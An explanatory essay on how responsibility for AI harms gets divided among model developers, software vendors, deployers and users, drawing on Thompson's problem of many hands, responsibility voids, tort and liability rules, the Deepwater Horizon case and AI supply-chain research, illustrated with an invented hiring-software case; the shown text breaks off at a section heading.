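# How organizational structure lets AI harms fall between responsible parties

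## The parties behind one AI decision, and the terms for who answers for it

Many AI systems that make decisions about people involve several organizations. One company trains a general-purpose model, another builds it into a product, and a third, whose staff act on the output, uses the product on its customers, patients or job applicants. When a decision harms someone, each party can usually point to something another party did, and each may be telling the truth. Political theorists call the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a harm the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI.

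An invented case makes it concrete. A model developer trains a large language model and licenses it to other companies. A vendor of hiring software builds the model into a product that reads job applications and ranks them. An employer buys the product, switches it on and chooses its settings. A recruiter on the employer's staff opens the ranked list and rejects whoever ranks low. One applicant, a well-qualified accountant, once took three years off to care for her father. Over two years she applies for several hundred openings, at this employer and at others with the same software, and receives several hundred rejections, all of them mistakes. (The lawsuit that a job applicant brought against Workday, a maker of hiring software, has roughly this shape.)

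Suppose four things together caused the rejections. The model learned from its training text to mildly associate career gaps with weak candidates. The vendor instructed the model to score "steady recent experience". The employer set the software to mark the bottom four-fifths of each list "not recommended". The recruiter, who had 400 applications for every opening, never opened a file with that mark. If any one of the four had been absent, the applicant would have had interviews.

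| Party | What it decided | What it could know | Its truthful excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data and method, and who may license the model | The model's general weaknesses, from its own tests | It made a general-purpose model and did not know how the vendor would score applicants |
| Vendor | The instructions to the model, the scoring, the options customers get | How the scoring works and, if it runs tests, how the scores treat different applicants | It did not train the model, and it rejected nobody |
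| Deployer (the employer) | Whether to buy, where to put the cut-off, how many files each recruiter handles | Whom it rejects and whom it hires | It cannot inspect the model and relied on the vendor's assurances |
| User (the recruiter) | Whom to reject | Whatever is in the files she opens | She followed her employer's procedure and had no time to read 400 applications |

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) divides the decisions in much the same way, from the training objective through standing instructions, safeguards and choice of audience to what the user types. Sources agree less on what to call the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls a company in the vendor's position the "deployer" and one in the employer's position the "user". The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the employer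 the "deployer".

The excuses are factually accurate. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while the companies using the models know the use but may never hear of the limitations. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a company using AI may be unaware of a risk, and all three could apply to the employer here. The developer may keep its test results confidential. The vendor may not have noticed that its scoring penalizes career gaps. Or the risk may arise only when the model's association is combined with the vendor's scoring instruction, so that neither company would find it by testing its own part alone. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would let someone isolate a failure and correct it easily.

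But an excuse can be true and still be weak. The vendor could have submitted pairs of identical applications, one with a career gap and one without, and compared the scores. That test takes little effort, and the vendor was better placed to run it than anyone else in the chain. The employer could have had someone read a random sample of the applications that scored below the cutoff. The developer's excuse looks stronger, though it weakens if hiring is an obvious use of the model. In NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US government's telecommunications agency found good reasons to hold developers accountable, because they have privileged knowledge, and deployers too, because the setting affects what a system actually does. It also wanted information about intended uses to go down the chain and information about actual effects to come back up.

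### Division inside a company and between companies

In this example, knowledge and tasks are also divided within companies. At the vendor, an engineer may have noticed that applicants with career gaps get lower scores, while the product manager who wrote the scoring instruction never heard about it. At the employer, an analyst chose the cut-off and the recruiter applied it.

People inside one company have a common boss, who can order them to share what they know, and the company has one set of assets to pay from. Courts can also treat the company as a single defendant. *Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, an employer may be liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work. The applicant can therefore sue the employer without suing the recruiter. This all reduces the difficulty,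 though it may still be hard to say what a company knew when no one employee knew all of it.

Nobody has that authority across companies. The employer has a contract with the vendor but not with the developer, and it cannot order the developer to hand over its test results. The applicant has no contract with either supplier and may not know they exist. She has to make a separate case against each company she sues.

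How much of the division falls between companies, rather than within one, is partly a business choice. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, systems that call another company's model over the internet, and systems that a supplier builds or adjusts for one customer. If the employer had built its own ranking system from scratch, one company would have been responsible for all four mistakes. Brown also warns that small companies that deal directly with customers may lack the power, access or skill to fix every risk they pass on, so a rule that makes the company closest to the customer answer for everything can hold it responsible for harm it could not have prevented.

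### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these three words interchangeably, and arguments about AI often go wrong there.

*Responsibility* here means having contributed to an outcome in a way that merits praise or blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes four senses of the word: causing something, having a task or duty that goes with a role, being morally responsible, and being legally liable. According to the paper, an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties. "The software rejected her" may therefore describe the cause accurately without settling who is to blame.

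*Accountability* means having to answer to someone. In the standard definition, from the political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a board or a parliament.

*Liability* means having to pay, or to suffer punishment, in law.

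Responsibility, accountability and liability can each occur without the others. If the developer's engineers saw the association with career gaps and released the model anyway, they bear some responsibility, but they may never have to explain themselves to anyone and may owe the applicant nothing. If the employer appoints a new head of hiring after the rejections and the board summons her to explain them, she is accountable for a system she did not choose, but she is neither blameworthy nor liable. If a recruiter discards files unread despite good training and regular checks, a court may hold the employer liable even though its managers did nothing wrong.

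The forum can hold someone to account for a harm only if it hears about the harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Securities filings are meant for investors, so they are a narrow test of how open companies are about harms. But they are also one of the few public records of AI risks, and the rejected accountant would probably learn nothing from them.

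### The rules on who pays

A *tort* is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. The most common kind is *negligence*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that she suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the injury. The applicant might argue that the vendor owed her a duty of care in designing the score and breached it by never testing the score on career gaps.

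She would have difficulty suing for negligence because most of what she lost is earnings. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without bodily harm or property damage. Discrimination law may serve her better if the gap is a proxy for a characteristic the law protects.

A developer may have a legal defence if it could not have foreseen the harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* set out how existing English law treats unintended harm. The taskforce considers that law largely adequate without special AI rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). But according to the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable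 or insufficiently tested uses, because such a model has so many possible uses. A company that builds an application is more exposed to liability, especially if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. Patching a product may therefore create a duty of care that the vendor would not otherwise have had.

*Strict liability* holds a party responsible for harm regardless of how careful it was. In its best-known form, product liability, a commercial seller pays for injuries caused by a defective product. If a court treated the ranking software as a defective product, and the applicant's lost earnings as an injury that product liability covers, the vendor would owe her damages even if it had tested the software thoroughly. Both conditions are doubtful. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), strict liability is attractive for harms with many contributors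 because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm.

The remaining terms concern how damages are divided among several defendants. Suppose a court values the applicant's loss at $100,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the employer and 20% to the developer, but the vendor has gone bankrupt.

Under *several liability* each defendant owes only its own share. The applicant collects $30,000 from the employer and $20,000 from the developer, and the missing $50,000 is her loss. Under *joint and several liability* she can collect the full $100,000 from the employer alone, or from the developer alone, and the defendants have to sort out the rest among themselves. By the count in Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, 14 US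 states apply pure several liability and seven apply pure joint and several liability. The other 29 use a mixture, in which a defendant owes the whole sum only if its fault reaches a set percentage. With that mark at 50%, only the bankrupt vendor reaches it, and the applicant is back to $50,000. (Some jurisdictions use the words "joint" and "several" in contradictory ways, as a casebook note to H2O's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* points out, so it pays to check what a given source means.)

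*Contribution* is a defendant's claim to get back part of what it paid. An employer that has paid the full $100,000 can claim $20,000 from the developer and $50,000 from the vendor. The vendor has no money, so the employer recovers only the developer's $20,000 and loses $80,000. Some laws divide contribution into equal shares, which is what "pro rata" means in the uniform act. Under those laws, the developer would owe a third of the total even though it had a fifth of the fault.

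*Indemnity* shifts the whole cost, by law or by contract. The employer may have signed an agreement to cover anything the vendor has to pay rejected applicants, in which case the employer pays for the vendor's mistake.

### What real supply chains look like

The invented chain has three companies in a line. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) examines real ones. Starting from 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the researchers searched the web for their partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model read the more than 13,000 documents they found and recorded each pair of linked organizations, the kind of tie between them and its direction. The researchers then checked 50 of the records by hand. Forty-five were right in every field, one listed a concluded deal as proposed,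 and four they could not check, for instance because the source page had disappeared. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links.

Counting only ties in which one organization supplies another, 852 organizations depend on OpenAI directly or through one intermediary, and 1,019 depend on Google in the same way. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so those clients, like the employer, depend on a company two steps away.

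A path on the map does not prove that a particular model passed from the first company to the last. The same tree runs from OpenAI to ByteDance and on to the car brands OMODA & JAECOO, but their in-car assistant uses ByteDance's own model. The accountant could learn from such a map who supplies whom in general, but not which model ranked her.

The network is also concentrated. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also compute the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the companies' squared shares. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. That number is about 28 for AI models, a group of 1,204 companies, and about 18 for chips and computing power, a group of 740. The shares are based on reported relationships rather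 than revenue, which the researchers expect to be more concentrated.

They also conclude that concentration is rising. Two of their measures, the share of the top tenth and the Gini coefficient of inequality, trend upward after 2023. But the equivalent number of equal-sized companies also rises, which by itself would mean less concentration. The evidence that concentration is high is stronger than the evidence that it is rising.

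Coverage is weakest where most of the harm happens. The searches were in English and began with the largest providers. Private deals are missing, and the filtering drops any organization with fewer than three records. A mid-sized employer that licenses ranking software would probably not appear.

Still, this structure helps to explain how one applicant can be rejected several hundred times. If a few developers supply many vendors, the same learned association can appear in products that seem to compete, and an applicant who gives up on one employer can meet the same model at the next. The developers are a few rich companies that have never heard of her, and the many smaller companies closer to her each contributed a little. When does dividing the work this way leave no one responsible for a harm, and what rule would make someone responsible?

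## The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to a single policy. Thompson thought that the two usual ways of assigning blame distort the idea of responsibility, and he defended a third.

One common answer is to blame whoever is at the top of the chain of command. But leaders control their subordinates imperfectly, so this can mean blaming them for things they could not have prevented. Leaders who announce that they take full responsibility also seldom suffer much for it, and the announcement often ends the search for whoever made the mistake, as Thompson observed again in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014).

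The other usual answer is to blame the organization, or everyone in it equally. That makes the engineer who objected to releasing a product as guilty as the manager who overruled her. Thompson accepts fining companies but objects to holding *only* the organization responsible, because its members still suffer many of the consequences, whatever part they played, and some of them will have to carry out the reforms.

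Thompson's own answer is to judge each person separately by two criteria. An official is responsible for an outcome only if something she did or failed to do was a cause of it (the causal criterion) and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion). Thompson made the causal criterion weak on purpose, as Dobel explains in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (1988), a review of his work. A person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without her. All four parties in the hiring example are causes by that test.

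Being a cause of harm only makes someone a candidate for blame. How much blame she deserves depends on the volitional criterion, which comes in degrees. Thompson added in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that these degrees need not match anyone's share of the compensation. People can also be blamed for what they did in earlier jobs. Thompson blamed Abe Beame, mayor of New York during a fiscal crisis, for the accounting practices that led to it, which dated from Beame's earlier years as the city's controller and budget director. He placed little blame on Beame for what he had to do as mayor to bring the crisis under control.

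### Which excuses work

Most of the argument is about when to accept an excuse, and each criterion has its own.

A person who says "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is denying that they caused the harm. In organizations the claim is often true, because one employee can replace another. But if it excuses the first person, it also excuses each possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) therefore amends the causal test so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been enough to produce it. Under this test, the vendor of the ranking software cannot excuse itself by pointing out that a rival would have sold the employer the same thing.

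"It wasn't my job" also denies causation. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, anonymous graduate students' notes on the 1980 article, Thompson accepts this excuse from people whose position really is remote from the decision. He does not automatically accept it from advisers, whose responsibility depends on how much influence they had. The vendor is a kind of adviser here, since it rejected nobody itself but supplied the ranking the recruiter relied on.

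Ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson argues that an executive is not excused if she should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, for instance because a drilling team had strong incentives to finish fast, even if she did not foresee that the team would skip a particular procedure. By the same reasoning, the vendor should have known that automatic scores often penalize something irrelevant, even if it did not guess that the problem would be career gaps.

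When people say "I had no choice", someone else has usually chosen their options. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and it is fair to judge his choice among the options he had. The recruiter could not have read all 400 applications, but she could have read ten of the files marked "not recommended" and told her manager what she found.

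Whether an individual can be held responsible also depends on how one describes the outcome. Although no one person produced several hundred wrongful rejections over two years, someone at the vendor did decide to sell a score without testing it, and can be held responsible for that decision. Thompson thinks that careful description and scepticism about excuses can make individuals answerable for much more than people usually suppose, but he concedes that this approach has limits. After an inquiry has blamed everyone for exactly what they did, the harm may still be greater than their combined faults.

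### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. She described it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability.

Blame normally requires both fault and causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the person at fault in software tends not to be the person who directly causes the harm. A programmer makes a mistake, and a user then does the thing that hurts someone. Programmers also reuse old code in new systems, so the people who wrote it may never have spoken to the people who now depend on it. On Thompson's weak test the programmer is also a cause, so she is still responsible, though the number of people involved makes this harder to see.

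Bugs are a barrier to accountability because people expect all software to contain errors, so an error no longer looks like something a person did wrong. People are tempted to blame the computer because it is often the nearest cause of the harm and does work for which a person used to answer. Once they have blamed it, they see no need to look further. Ownership without liability is a barrier because software companies keep the rights of an owner while disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service, so a company may owe nothing even when everyone knows it was at fault.

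In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Nissenbaum and three colleagues revisit the list and argue that machine learning strengthens all four barriers. The career-gap penalty illustrates the point about bugs. The model learned its part of the penalty from training text, so there is no faulty line of code to find, and the developer can easily dismiss the problem as normal for such models.

### Responsibility voids and fragmented responsibility

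Thompson and Nissenbaum say that responsibility is hard to locate. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees examine mathematically whether it can vanish altogether. They consider a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if she was capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong, her action was a cause of that feature, and she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to it.

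Under the NESS test for causation, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without the act. Suppose two factories each dump enough poison to kill the fish in a river. The fish would still have died if either factory had dumped nothing, so neither counts as a cause under the simpler "but for" test. Both count as causes under the NESS test, because each factory's poison was sufficient by itself.

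The avoidance condition uses the probability ρ(A, s) that option s will *not* contribute to feature A, given what the person expects others to do. She is responsible for A if she contributed to it and another option had a higher ρ than the one she chose, even if she could not have prevented A.

One example is a hiring committee in an economics department that must choose between two social choice theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. In the smallest version, the committee has three members. The chair votes for Ben, one member votes for Alice and the other votes for Charlie. The chair's vote breaks the tie, so Ben gets the job.

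The member who voted for Alice was a cause of the department's hiring a social choice theorist. Her vote and the chair's together guaranteed that result, however the third member voted. The chair's vote alone would not have guaranteed it, because the other two votes could both have gone to Charlie. She could also have avoided contributing to it. If she thought each colleague equally likely to pick any of the three candidates, a vote for Alice would contribute in seven of the nine possible cases, and a vote for Charlie in none. So she is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist. But she is not responsible for the hiring of a man, since voting for Alice was the best way to avoid it. By the same reasoning, the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a social choice theorist. The chair is responsible for both.

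Fragmented responsibility can leave a responsibility void, which is an outcome with some feature for which nobody is responsible. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each has to guess between Grand Central Station and the Café Central. If they guess differently, each is responsible for going where he went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had an option that made it less likely.

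Braham and van Hees call a decision procedure *complete* if it never produces a void, and *uniform* if everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features. A dictator is someone who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do. They prove that every procedure that is both complete and uniform has a dictator. So a procedure without a dictator can rule out voids only if it allows fragmented responsibility.

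The proof goes roughly like this. Someone pushes for x when she takes the option most likely to contribute to x. In a complete and uniform procedure, anyone who is responsible for one feature of the outcome is responsible for all of them. So if a group gets x while everyone else pushes for something different, that group can always get x. Suppose the smallest group that can force x has at least two members, and that one member pushes for y, the rest of the group for x, and everyone outside the group for z.

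- If z wins, the outsiders can force z, which is impossible because the group can force x.
- If x wins, the group did not need that member, so it was not the smallest.
- If y wins, she can force y alone. A similar step shows that she can then force x alone, so again the group was not the smallest.

The smallest group that can force this outcome therefore has one member. The same is true of every other outcome, and two people cannot each have the power to force a different outcome, so a single person can force every outcome.

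The proof assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes and that every grouping of outcomes counts as a feature, however trivial. It also assumes that people have only reasonable options, know the rules and everyone's options, and are unsure only about what the others will choose. Finally, the option that most favours an outcome must also be the best way to avoid contributing to its opposite, although Braham and van Hees acknowledge that it may be difficult to establish exactly when this holds. The theorem guarantees only that *some* combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, not that either is common.

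Braham and van Hees mean their model to cover chains of decisions as well as committees, so one can treat each company in the hiring example as a single decision-maker. The model needs at least three outcomes, such as interviewed, rejected after someone read the file, and rejected unread. Whether this chain has a dictator depends on who can overrule the software. A recruiter with plenty of time could bring about any of the three outcomes, and would therefore be a dictator. A recruiter with 400 files has the authority to do so but not the time. If nobody else has that power in practice either, the companies can be sure of avoiding a void only if they accept different responsibilities: the developer for the learned association, the vendor for the scoring, and the employer for the cut-off and the workload.

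That seems acceptable, and Braham and van Hees also prefer fragmentation to voids. A void would let culpable managers escape and leave nobody with a reason to prevent the harm from recurring. The drawback of fragmentation is that someone has to decide whether writing a bad score is worse than setting a harsh cut-off, and each company will dispute the answer.

The assumption about knowledge fits supply chains worst. Braham and van Hees describe *epistemic voids*, in which everyone has a false but justified belief about the situation and so sees no way of doing better. They argue that these voids are rare in committees but admit that the argument is not very convincing elsewhere. Companies often have an accountability horizon, beyond which they cannot see who else is involved or what those parties do, and this makes such beliefs more likely. If the vendor reasonably believes that the developer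 tested for career gaps, and the developer reasonably believes that nobody will use its model to score applicants, then neither is responsible. In the hiring example, the vendor's belief would not be reasonable, because the vendor could easily have run a test.

### A decision that everyone opposed

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that responsibility voids also arise when everyone knows exactly what is happening. In the example that Futility Closet retells in *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), three employees decide whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

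| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three employees oppose the proposal, so it fails if they vote on it as a whole. But it can pass if they vote on each question separately and accept whatever the majority answers imply, a result known as the discursive dilemma. If they use the second method and the pay cut does serious harm, each employee can truthfully say that she opposed it.

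Pettit concludes that the group is responsible but none of its members is. He calls this the "problem of no hands", as Braham and van Hees report in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). He worries that people could exploit it by organizing themselves so that they benefit from a harm and none of them is to blame. Holding the group responsible would close that loophole.

Braham and van Hees reply that each employee could have voted differently. Every question passed by two votes to one, so employee A could have defeated the proposal by voting that the measure would not work, even though she thought it would. There is a void only if voting insincerely is wrong, and they think it is a reasonable option.

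This is a good reply for a committee choosing a policy. It is less convincing when an organization splits a decision into technical questions and asks an expert about each. If employee A is the engineer whose job is to assess the danger, she should not misreport it to get the result she wants. Still, somebody decided to combine the answers that way, and that person may not have an excuse.

On Pettit's account, a company can also be held responsible as a group because it has procedures for reaching decisions. The developer, vendor and employer in the hiring example never decide anything together, so they are not a group that can be held responsible in this way.

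### Responsibility gaps and accountability sinks

People often confuse the problem of many hands with two other ideas. One is the *responsibility gap*, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control, and Matthias argued that it would then be unfair to blame either of them. This gap comes from the machine's unpredictability, so it can arise even when one inventor builds and runs the machine alone. The problem of many hands doesn't require a machine, as Thompson's governments show. The rejected accountant's case is mostly a problem of many hands, because a simple test would have revealed the penalty but it was nobody's job to run one.

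An *accountability sink*, a term from Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), is an arrangement that stops complaints from reaching anyone who could act on them. For example, an airline adopts a strict rebooking policy, and stranded passengers can speak only to gate staff who can't change it. The executive who wrote the policy may be clearly responsible, but she never has to answer to the passengers. A single company can create an accountability sink. The accountant faces one too if her rejections come from an email address that accepts no replies.

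### The Deepwater Horizon spill

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded in April 2010. Eleven workers died and nearly 5 million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had cemented the well. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by all three companies. In September 2014 the federal judge Carl Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

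The companies did different things wrong, so this is better described as fragmented responsibility than as a responsibility void. Supervisors had ignored early warnings that key equipment might fail, including the blowout preventer, which was meant to seal the well in an emergency. According to Thompson, many people had both the knowledge and the authority to change the practices behind the errors, but the pressure to save time and money evidently outweighed safety. The percentages turn the companies' different wrongs into amounts of a single quantity. A court has to do something like that to divide a bill, but the result does little to help anyone who wants to know what to fix.

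The three shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the government. The main regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations. Thompson thinks its officials may be as responsible for the disaster as many of the people at BP. The shares also do not distinguish between people in the same company. The same figure would cover a supervisor who ignored a warning and the colleague who gave it.

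Part of the problem was that several government agencies shared oversight and none had overall authority. The Minerals Management Service had to promote drilling as well as regulate it, and Thompson argues that promotion would probably have taken priority even if the agency had not been corrupt.

### Naming someone to answer for the structure

Thompson's remedy, which he calls *design responsibility*, is to make particular people responsible for an organization's structure. Looking for whoever designed a bad structure tends to lead back to the problem of many hands, because the structure grew out of many decisions over many years and some of the designers have left. Thompson therefore assigns responsibility in advance. After a disaster, an independent inquiry separates individual mistakes from structural defects. Named overseers then monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes.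 If they neglect this duty and the organization fails again, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the failure.

An inquiry has to establish who did what. The commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and the most prominent failure it listed was a "failure of imagination". Thompson complains that nobody can redesign a job on the basis of that finding. A reformer needs to know who failed to pass on which information, and whether that person could have done otherwise.

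Overseers need both independence and knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know most about drilling have usually worked in the industry or have friends there. For offshore oil, Thompson favours dividing the agency's conflicting tasks, as the government did when it split the agency into three, and adding a citizens' advisory council. An earlier federal panel had outlined such councils of 10 to 20 members, including people who live near the site. Alaska got one after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but a bill to require them in other regions failed in Congress.

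An obvious objection is that this remedy for too many hands adds more of them. Thompson admits the irony, but answers that the new overseers would have no other task and no interest that conflicts with oversight. He would also generally place them beside existing bodies rather than above them, because overseers of overseers would duplicate each other's work and need overseers themselves. This partly answers the objection, because a named person whose job is to check the structure cannot say that the job was someone else's. But if she lacks information or authority, she can still say, like everyone else, that she did not know or had no choice.

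Oversight is harder in a chain of companies because the vendor can appoint an overseer for its own testing, but no company can appoint one for the whole chain. The closest case Thompson discusses is that of credit-rating agencies. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and an agency that gave poor ratings could expect to lose the business. The US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new issue of securities, with the bank still paying, but Congress dropped the proposal from the final law. A similar board could assign testers to hiring software at the vendor's expense, but it would also need a law.

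## Why firms in an AI supply chain cannot see one another's risks

Overseeing a whole AI supply chain requires knowing which companies are in it and what each one does, and often none of the companies knows this. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) traces much of the problem to the way companies now buy AI, as a service that someone else runs.

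### How selling AI as a service separates control from knowledge

Business software used to come on a disk. The buyer could not read the source code, but the software ran on the buyer's own computers and stayed the same until somebody installed a new version. With AI as a service, the model stays on servers that its developer owns or rents. In the hiring example, the vendor's product sends each application to the developer through an API, a set of commands that lets one company's software use another's. The developer's servers run the model and return a score, and the vendor pays for each request. According to Cobbe and colleagues, such services come with standard contracts, at least for small customers, and with few checks on who the customer is or what it intends to do.

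The developer therefore still controls the model after selling access to it. The vendor and the employer know how recruiters use the scores but cannot change the model.

Since nobody is in charge of the whole chain, Cobbe and colleagues want accountability to follow what each company does. A company that only stores the applications matters less than the vendor, because the vendor could switch to another storage company without changing any scores.

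The law can be wrong about which firm controls the other. European data protection law distinguishes a "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions and has fewer duties. Under the usual interpretation, the customer of an AI service is the controller and the provider is its processor. But the customer may be a small company that accepted a take-it-or-leave-it contract and has no access to the provider's systems.

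A company generally knows whom it deals with, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but not who comes after that. Cobbe and colleagues named this limit the *accountability horizon*. For the employer, the vendor is one step away and the developer two. The contractor that labelled the developer's training data is three steps away, and the employer has probably never heard of it.

This is a problem for any rule that requires companies to assess their risks. To do so, a company must know how the developer built the model and how people use it, and Cobbe and colleagues think that in many cases no company knows enough about both. They conclude that effective risk management is "difficult if not impossible". This conclusion seems too strong for the hiring example, where the vendor could have found the career-gap penalty without knowing anything about the training data. It is more convincing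 for risks that nobody has thought to test for, because testers need some idea of where to look.

Services can also change after the sale. A vendor that tested its scores in January may be selling different ones in June because the developer has updated the model. The companies involved can also vary from one use to the next, and it may be possible to identify them only after the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a service that detects a face in a video sends the image to a second service, which identifies the person and passes the result to a third, which raises an alert. If no face appears, the second and third services do nothing.

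Finally, the chains cross borders. Developers often hire contractors abroad to clean and label training data, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that they do so partly because weaker privacy and labour laws lower costs and legal risk. If the rejected accountant wanted to know how the model came to associate career gaps with weak candidates, some of the records might be in a country where her court cannot demand them. The EU and California have laws that apply to companies abroad, but these laws are difficult to enforce.

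### What each company can inspect

In a typical arrangement, the three companies in the hiring example would have roughly this view of one rejection:

| | Model developer | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and internal tests | Yes | Only what the developer discloses | Only what reaches it through the vendor |
| Version of the model that produced the score | Yes | Only if the developer identifies versions | Only if the vendor passes it on |
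| Scoring instruction | Passes through its servers, but staff may have no right or reason to read it | Yes | Only what the vendor discloses |
| The application and its score | Pass through its servers, as above | Yes | Yes |
| Cut-off and recruiters' workload | No | Perhaps the cut-off | Yes |
| Whether the rejected applicant would have done the job well | No | No | No |

No company can fill in the whole table, and nobody can fill in the last row. The employer sees how its hires perform, but it learns nothing about the applicants it rejects unless it interviews some of them.

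The instruction and the applications reach the developer's servers. Providers can monitor how customers use their services, and Cobbe and colleagues note that some use customers' data to improve their products. So contracts and the developer's own choices account for part of what it doesn't see. The vendor has less choice, because it cannot inspect a model that runs on someone else's computers.

Customers who notice a fault in a shared model may have no way to reach the company that can fix it. One vendor sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's face recognition. A university whose students had trouble with the software would presumably complain to the vendor, which could not repair Amazon's model.

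### How engineers describe their own part

Engineers could in principle look beyond the part they are working on. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 people who build AI, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The interviewees readily agreed that AI systems could do harm, but they almost always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team.

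Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with *modularity*, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but the interviewees also treated the people before and after them in the chain as something they did not need to know about.

One engineer built a machine-translation demonstration from open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had written, and said final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. He did not expect anyone to check his own part for bias, because its purpose was to show speed and accuracy.

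A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for defence clients described program managers as a buffer between him and the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He approved of the company changing its procedures to keep him out of conversations with customers altogether.

A *model card* is a short document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. It is one of the few ways that knowledge about a model could pass from one company to the next. Several interviewees saw writing this documentation as a low-status chore, and teams commonly gave it to contractors. Someone who did not build the model may therefore have written the document that later users depend on.

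The same people could see harms when they stepped outside their role. A client asked one engineer's team for what it called "object tracking". The engineer, who may have been the only one to watch the client's videos, saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. The system would have recorded them as idle whenever they rested. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client left.

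The study had 27 participants, some of whom the researchers found through existing contacts, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. It also did not measure whether modular work leads to more harm. It does show that the accountability horizon is partly a habit, since the technical lead could have talked to customers and was glad not to.

### Risks that no component has alone

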